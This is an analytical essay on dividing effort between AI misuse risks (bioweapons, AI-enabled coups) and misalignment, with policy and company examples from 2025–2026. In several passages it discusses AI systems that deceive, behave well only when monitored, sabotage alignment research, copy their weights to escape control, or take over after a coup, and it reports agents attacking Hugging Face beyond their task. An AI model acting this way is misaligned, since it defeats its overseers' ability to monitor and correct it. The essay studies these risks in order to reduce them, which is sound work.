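Fear of a rival may explain some of that investment. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, said he had believed the Americans were secretly running one too, though they had ended theirs in 1969. Political scientists call this kind of problem the security dilemma, in which one country arms to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and arms as well, and both end up less safe.

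Nathan Paxton argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* (September 2026) that competition over AI could have the same effect. American politicians and executives, including Amodei, want to keep the American lead in AI and exclude China. Some people in the same debate describe AI as a technology that might end humanity. Chinese leaders could reasonably see exclusion from it as a threat, whatever American officials tell them. Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders tend to assume the worst about a rival and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. American success in AI might therefore make China more suspicious of American intentions in biology.

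Such suspicion is hard to dispel in biology because vaccine research and weapons research use the same tools. Paxton offers an expert's argument but no new information about what any government is planning. If he is right, the danger from state weapons could grow before AI is much help in building them, because the danger depends partly on what governments expect AI to do later. It would then keep growing for as long as the competition intensified. In that case, Amodei's plan for democracies to outclass autocracies militarily could provoke the weapons programmes it is meant to deter.

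### Rivals, institutions and AI that refuses

Rival countries are one obstacle to a global seizure of power. A nuclear-armed state can threaten to retaliate against an invasion, and states can use drones and hackers for defence as well as attack. But Amodei argues that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or disrupt the satellites that detect launches, and that a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never give rivals an obvious moment to retaliate. Other defences would need comparably powerful AI, which a rival won't have if the leading country uses its own AI to extend its lead.

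These replies show only that deterrence could fail. The more serious limit of this counterargument is that a balance between countries doesn't protect citizens from their own governments. Several governments with powerful AI could deter one another and still use it to repress their own populations.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power isn't in itself a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why courts, elections and other means of correction fail. Martin rates global totalitarianism as implausible for a similar reason. Totalitarian states have been rare, and he finds it hard to imagine how one could come to control the whole world without a war. He considers a modest increase in authoritarianism much more likely, and that would be far less bad than an AI takeover.

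Institutions protect best against a sudden and obvious coup. But *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research finding that modern democracies more often decline because an elected leader gradually weakens the limits on their power. Soldiers then never receive a single shocking order that they might refuse, and AI could help such a leader without any one step looking like a seizure of power.

AI systems might also refuse unlawful orders, which would restore the check that human soldiers provide. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in the *Fordham Law Review*, propose designing AI agents to follow the law. A Lawfare article on the same proposal argues that, for high-stakes work, governments should use only agents trained to refuse to break a core set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law.

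Existing models are a long way from this. *PowerBench* (2026) tested American and Chinese models on requests for help in shifting power. The models refused 23.6% of requests in which the user would gain power at someone else's expense, but only 3.1% of those in which the user would gain power and nobody would lose it. They refused more often when a whole society would lose power. But individual models' average refusal rates ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%, and a would-be dictator can choose the model that refuses least. If a plot needed 20 separate requests and the model had a 1.3% chance of refusing each, there would be a 77% chance that it refused none of them.

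Two hundred human officers would each decide whether to obey an order, but copies of one AI model may all obey or all refuse. The people who control the model's training could therefore make it a more dependable check than an army of humans, or remove the check altogether.

Models that refuse too often can help people who abuse power. *Blind Refusal* (2026) asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust or absurd, had justified exceptions, or came from an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of the time. They discussed the reasons against the rule in most of their answers, but this rarely led them to help. After a coup, models like these might refuse to help people resist the new government because its rules forbid resistance.

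A company can also write limits into its contracts, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened the company to make it remove some of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic and the Department of War*, stresses that these limits were terms of use the Pentagon had agreed to and weren't built into the model's code. They therefore depend on the company's willingness to enforce them against its own government. He also reports Amodei's argument that humans should stay involved in military decisions partly because they might refuse or report an illegal order.

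### Alignment under narrow control

An AI that reliably does what its controllers want is safer for everyone only if the controllers are trustworthy or answer to many other people. Otherwise alignment can make a seizure of power easier, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue. A simple formula shows when this matters:

**Chance of a seizure of power = a × h + (1 − a) × t**

Here *a* is the chance that alignment succeeds, *h* is the chance that a small group seizes power if alignment succeeds, and *t* is the chance that AI takes over if alignment fails. The formula leaves out coups that use misaligned AI.

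To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that *t* is 40%. If control over AI is broad and *h* is 10%, raising *a* from 50% to 90% cuts the total risk from 25% to 13%, although the part due to humans rises from 5% to 9%. If control is narrow and *h* is 50%, the same progress on alignment raises the total from 45% to 49%. Better alignment therefore reduces the total risk whenever *t* is larger than *h*, and keeping control broad keeps *h* small.

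Martin also finds totalitarianism more worrying if alignment succeeds and AI progress is very fast, because whoever controlled the first such system could take over easily. He thinks this combination is unlikely. Slower progress would give rivals time to catch up and institutions time to react.

The two dangers can also arrive together. One commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that a successful coup would be a sign that alignment was working, since the AI would have handed power back to the person who asked for it. But the attempt would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust it with weapons and government systems and couldn't easily bring in other people to check it. A coup that began as misuse could then turn into an AI takeover, perhaps within days.

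A president or general starts with an office, loyal subordinates and legal authority, so he needs less from AI to seize power than a misaligned AI running on a company's server would. Humans could therefore probably seize power somewhat earlier than a misaligned AI could. But a human seizure of power becomes easier as AI replaces more soldiers and officials, which is also when a misaligned AI would have the most power within reach. Unlike the danger of AI takeover, the danger of humans seizing power doesn't go away once people learn to align AI.

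## Dividing policy and research effort between the two risks

Even if catastrophic misuse becomes possible first, it could be a mistake for a government to spend its whole safety budget on misuse and turn to misalignment later, because urgency is only one reason to work on a problem.

### Five factors besides urgency

Five other things matter: how large the risk is, how long a solution takes, how much other people are already doing, how far extra work helps, and whether that work also affects the other risk. One formula covers all five:

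**Lives saved by extra work = expected deaths × share of the risk removed in time + lives saved from the other risk**

*Expected deaths* is the size of the risk. The *share removed* depends on how hard the problem is and how many people are already working on it. Work counts only if it finishes *in time*, so a solution that takes ten years does not help with a danger that arrives in five years. *Lives saved from the other risk* can be negative, for example if research that makes models more obedient also makes them more useful to attackers.

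The earlier estimates put expected deaths from human-caused epidemics at 37,500 a year once AI matches top virologists, and expected deaths from AI takeover at 20 million a year once AI triples the speed of AI research. Suppose 100 extra people could cut the risk of a human-caused epidemic by 5%, saving an average of 1,875 lives a year. They would save as many lives by working on misalignment if they cut the risk of takeover by about 0.01%. But the lowest tournament forecast implies only about 10,000 expected deaths a year from an AI catastrophe. If that forecast is right, they would have to cut the risk by about 19% to save as many lives.

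Adding people to a field usually reduces risk more when few already work there. Suppose each doubling of a field's workforce removes a tenth of the risk it works on. A hundred recruits would then remove about 1.4% of the risk in a field of 1,000 people, and 10% in a field of 100. Efforts to prevent misuse also get help from organizations with their own reasons to act. Banks pay to keep hackers out, and health ministries prepared for epidemics long before chatbots existed. For misalignment, AI companies have a commercial reason to make their models follow instructions, but less reason to pay for research on a model that follows instructions only when it is being monitored.

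### When work on the later risk has to start first

A longer example, with invented dates, shows how lead time can reverse the order of work. Suppose that in January 2027 only one team of experts can work on the two problems, and it must take them one at a time. Each problem needs a year of the team's work. Other people then need six months to install the defences against misuse, but three years to test the solution to misalignment on several generations of models.

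| | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Danger begins | January 2030 | January 2031 |
| Team's own work | 12 months | 12 months |
| Installation or testing by others | 6 months | 36 months |
| Latest safe start | July 2028 | January 2027 |
| Ready if the team starts with misuse | July 2028 | January 2032 |
| Ready if the team starts with misalignment | July 2029 | January 2031 |

Misuse becomes dangerous a year before misalignment, but the team has to start with misalignment to have both solutions ready in time. If it starts with misuse, the misuse solution is ready 18 months early and the misalignment solution is a year late.

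This works only because the team is free for other work during the three years of testing. If misalignment took four years of the team's own work, the team couldn't meet both deadlines. It would solve misalignment a year late if it started with misuse, and finish the defences against misuse two and a half years late if it started with misalignment. Starting with misuse, which has the nearer deadline, would then be sensible unless a year's exposure to misalignment was much worse than two and a half years' exposure to misuse.

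When to start therefore depends on how much of the lead time is spent waiting. New researchers take years to train, and a law can take years to pass, but some alignment work can't begin until the models it studies exist. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He now thinks that models are a rich source of evidence, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before they reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, it was reasonable to postpone some of this work in 2023, but it no longer is.

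### Misuse as practice

The best argument for starting with misuse is that working on it prepares people for misalignment. In his 2023 Senate testimony, Amodei said that long-term risks were too abstract and distant for policymakers to approach easily, and that it might be best to deal with them "indirectly by addressing more imminent risks that serve as practice for them".

Much of the institutional work is the same for both risks. Governments need inspectors who understand AI, and companies need to get used to delaying a launch when a test goes badly. A company that has never delayed a launch over biological weapons risk may not manage to do it over misalignment, a danger that nobody can measure. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 partly for practice.

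Misuse also has clearer tests, since an inspector can compare a model's score with a virologist's. Clear tests matter because rules are hard to change once they are law. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that when Anthropic gave itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, requirements that mattered very little could easily take up 95% of the effort. Legislators are less likely to write such requirements if they begin with the risk they understand better.

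It is also easier to get people to agree about misuse than about misalignment. In June 2026 the heads of several AI companies asked Congress in a letter to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their sales and keep records of their orders (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). A Republican and a Democratic senator had already introduced a screening bill in February. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, lists Nobel laureates and national security experts from both parties among the signers (*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

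According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, almost every AI leader its reporters ask in private names a killer pathogen as the biggest worry. This is weaker evidence of support for DNA screening than it looks, because the AI chiefs gave up little by signing the letter. Screening puts most of its costs on another industry. Some DNA manufacturers also signed, which is stronger evidence. Whether the AI chiefs would support a rule that delayed their own companies' models would be a better test of how far they agree.

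### What the practice leaves out

Working on the main defences against misuse teaches developers little about an AI that deceives them. Filters and access limits are designed for a model that the developer controls as a tool, but a deceptive model is already inside these defences, as Shah and colleagues point out.

The two risks also need different tests. Ten years of testing models on biology wouldn't show researchers how to tell a well-aligned model from one that behaves well only because it has recognised an alignment test.

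The record so far suggests that the practice carries over only partly. OpenAI had treated its models as High in biology for a year when its agents attacked Hugging Face, yet its security monitoring didn't raise an alarm until almost ten weeks after the agents' first note. Anthropic had run its ASL-3 safeguards for 15 months when it published its August 2026 risk report, and METR found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. But both companies already had security teams, published frameworks and relationships with outside testers. Without these, outsiders might have learned much less about either failure.

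In 2023, while Amodei was asking senators to focus policy on misuse, Anthropic was already testing for early signs of the long-term risks and studying how to read a model's internal workings. It may be best for legislatures to start with a danger they can define and for researchers to start with the problem that will take them longest.

Alignment research has also helped against misuse. Anthropic used constitutional AI to make its 2023 models less likely to help with biological weapons. Work on the later risk can therefore reduce the earlier one, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that making models more helpful and honest can also increase the risk of misuse.

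### Leaving alignment work to AI

Another reason to postpone alignment work is that AI may soon do it better. In August 2026, researchers found that AI agents can already reduce well-defined alignment failures.

Suppose a known failure would take people 36 months to fix, and in two years AI will be able to do the same work 12 times as fast. If people wait two years and then have AI spend three months on it, the failure is fixed after 27 months, nine months sooner than if they start today. They can also work on something else in the meantime.

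This argument works only for failures that somebody has already identified and found a way to measure. With such a measure, an AI agent can tell whether a method works. Nobody has a reliable measure of whether a capable model is hiding its aims. A method that lowers the measured rate of deception might only teach a model to deceive in ways that the measure doesn't detect.

An AI doing alignment research could also be misaligned itself. It could then recommend methods that leave its own aims unchanged, and people who had put off learning to check such work would struggle to notice. It therefore makes sense to postpone reducing known failures that AI will soon handle easily, but not to postpone finding new kinds of failure, measuring them and checking AI's research. People need to do that work before they can safely hand over the rest.

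The same reasoning applies to misuse, since AI could also take over much of the work of writing filters and repairing software, where success is easier to check. If anything, this is a reason to keep human researchers on the less measurable parts of alignment.

### How companies divide their effort

No public source appears to break down AI safety spending by companies, governments and charities into misuse and misalignment. The available figures cover single companies or projects, and most combine spending on the two risks.

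The most recent staff figures come from Anthropic. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment and security work, and in November 2026 it was moving over 100 more from the teams that make models more capable to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Alignment work addresses misalignment, safeguards mostly address misuse, and security and monitoring help with both, so we can't tell from the total how Anthropic divided the added effort between the two risks.

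Computing power is another measure of effort. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI, but the team broke up within a year. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. That suggests a large effort against misalignment, but it is little evidence of how much research goes into making models trustworthy.

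Companies' written policies used to lean towards misuse. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous abilities, but only some covered persuasion or, to a limited extent, deception. Raman and colleagues warned against focusing narrowly on the misuse of advanced capabilities. But they were at least as worried about neglecting discrimination and damage to democracy as takeover, so they would not necessarily want the effort to move to misalignment.

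Counting publications would make misuse look more neglected than it is. Researchers often withhold the details of work on biological weapons, as Anthropic did in 2023, whereas most alignment research is safe to publish. The count would also miss health officials and security engineers who reduce the risk of misuse without calling their work AI safety.

Companies could fill much of this gap by reporting how many staff and how much computing power they assign to work on misuse, work on misalignment, and work that helps with both. Until they do, claims that either risk is neglected will rest mostly on impressions.

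### Laws, accords and proposals

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These include models that give expert help with CBRN weapons, carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evade their developer's control. Developers must also say how they deal with models that get around oversight inside the company. The law relies on disclosure and doesn't set a maximum level of risk or require outsiders to test a model.

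Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

Amodei supported SB 53 as a way to learn about risks before anyone knew enough to regulate them. By June 2026 he thought disclosure was no longer enough. He proposed testing models and letting the government block any that posed unacceptable risks in any of four areas: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, and suggested that either a government agency or private testers under government inspection could evaluate the models.

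Amodei asked for a slowdown in September because of two dangers that were both closer to misalignment than to misuse. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

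Amodei's November outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Pacing would mean blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for research, but *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he prefers blocking because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology.

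Between those two essays, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. The controls should cover alignment and unintended hacking as well as cyber, biological and chemical risks.

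| Policy | Misuse | Misalignment | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyberattack | Loss of control | Voluntary way to comply with a law |
| SB 53, September 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyberattack | Models that evade control or oversight | Law |
| Letter on synthetic DNA, June 2026 | Biological weapons | Only indirectly | Request to Congress |
| Amodei's testing proposal, June 2026 | Cyberattack, biological weapons | Loss of control, automated research | Proposal |
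| White House Accord, September 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Alignment, unintended hacking | Voluntary |
| Amodei's pacing plan, September and November 2026 | Covered by tests and thresholds | Main reason for the plan | Proposal, with some steps in force at Anthropic |

Five of the six policies in the table address both risks, so policymakers have mostly not treated the order in which the risks might arrive as a reason to postpone work on misalignment. The policies differ more in their force. The only one that is itself a law relies on disclosure. The accord asks for outside audits but creates no legal duty. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

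For now, a law that treats misuse and misalignment identically will probably do more about misuse. An auditor can check whether a filter blocks questions about pathogens, but neither auditors nor companies have reliable tests for whether a model is aligned.

The letter on DNA is the exception because it deals with one physical bottleneck. Screening would still help a little against misalignment. If a misaligned AI persuaded someone to make a pathogen, that person would need to buy the same materials a terrorist would, and screening would work the same way on both orders.

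Anthropic's delays show that work on the two risks competes for the same time. Johnson reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters weren't good enough, and limited the internal use of one model while it improved monitoring. It also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Rojas notes that smaller research projects still under way will let Anthropic make up some of the delay.

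Under the more modest speed limit, Anthropic will wait two weeks after training each new frontier model before using it to help make later ones more capable. In *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), the commentator Michael Parekh points out that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait slows the next model and gives safety and security researchers, who can use the new model in the meantime, a small head start.

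### Measures that serve both risks

Securing a model's weights is probably the clearest example of a measure that reduces both risks. Someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards, and a misaligned model that copies its weights elsewhere can escape its developer's control. Anthropic's limit on outgoing data slows both theft and escape. Security doesn't help if the developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, or if a misaligned model does its damage from inside the company.

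Outside evaluators can also look for both dangers if a company gives them access. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture access to its models similar to what its employees have. METR specialises in autonomous AI and SecureBio in biology, so the same rules on access and confidentiality serve experts on both risks. How much this helps depends on whether the evaluators can publish their findings. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, but didn't.

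Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* points out that slowing AI development gives people more time for everything else, including making biological laboratories safer and improving alignment. Some supporters of pacing care mainly about one risk. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a country or worldwide, and focuses on reducing existential risk.

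Pacing may do less to prevent misuse if it applies only to the leading companies. The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model in December 2026. If all the leaders slowed down by six weeks and open-weight developers didn't, defenders would lose nearly half of their head start with the stronger models. Open-weight developers might slow down too, since they learn from the leaders, but policymakers can't count on that when planning against misuse.

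Shared measures, which reduce both risks, are especially attractive when nobody is sure which risk is larger. Suppose one risk is four times the size of the other, and a budget can remove either 6% of both or 10% of one. If the smaller risk counts as one unit of harm, the shared measure prevents 0.3 units. A specialised measure prevents 0.4 units if it targets the larger risk and 0.1 if it targets the smaller, or 0.25 on average for someone with an even chance of choosing correctly. The shared measure is better for anyone less than two-thirds sure which risk is larger.

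Someone who is confident that AI takeover is hundreds of times worse than catastrophic misuse should therefore still prefer specialised work on misalignment, if it helps at all. Each risk also has parts that shared measures do little to address. For example, better security won't provide masks in an epidemic, and outside evaluators can't detect a deceptive model until somebody works out how.
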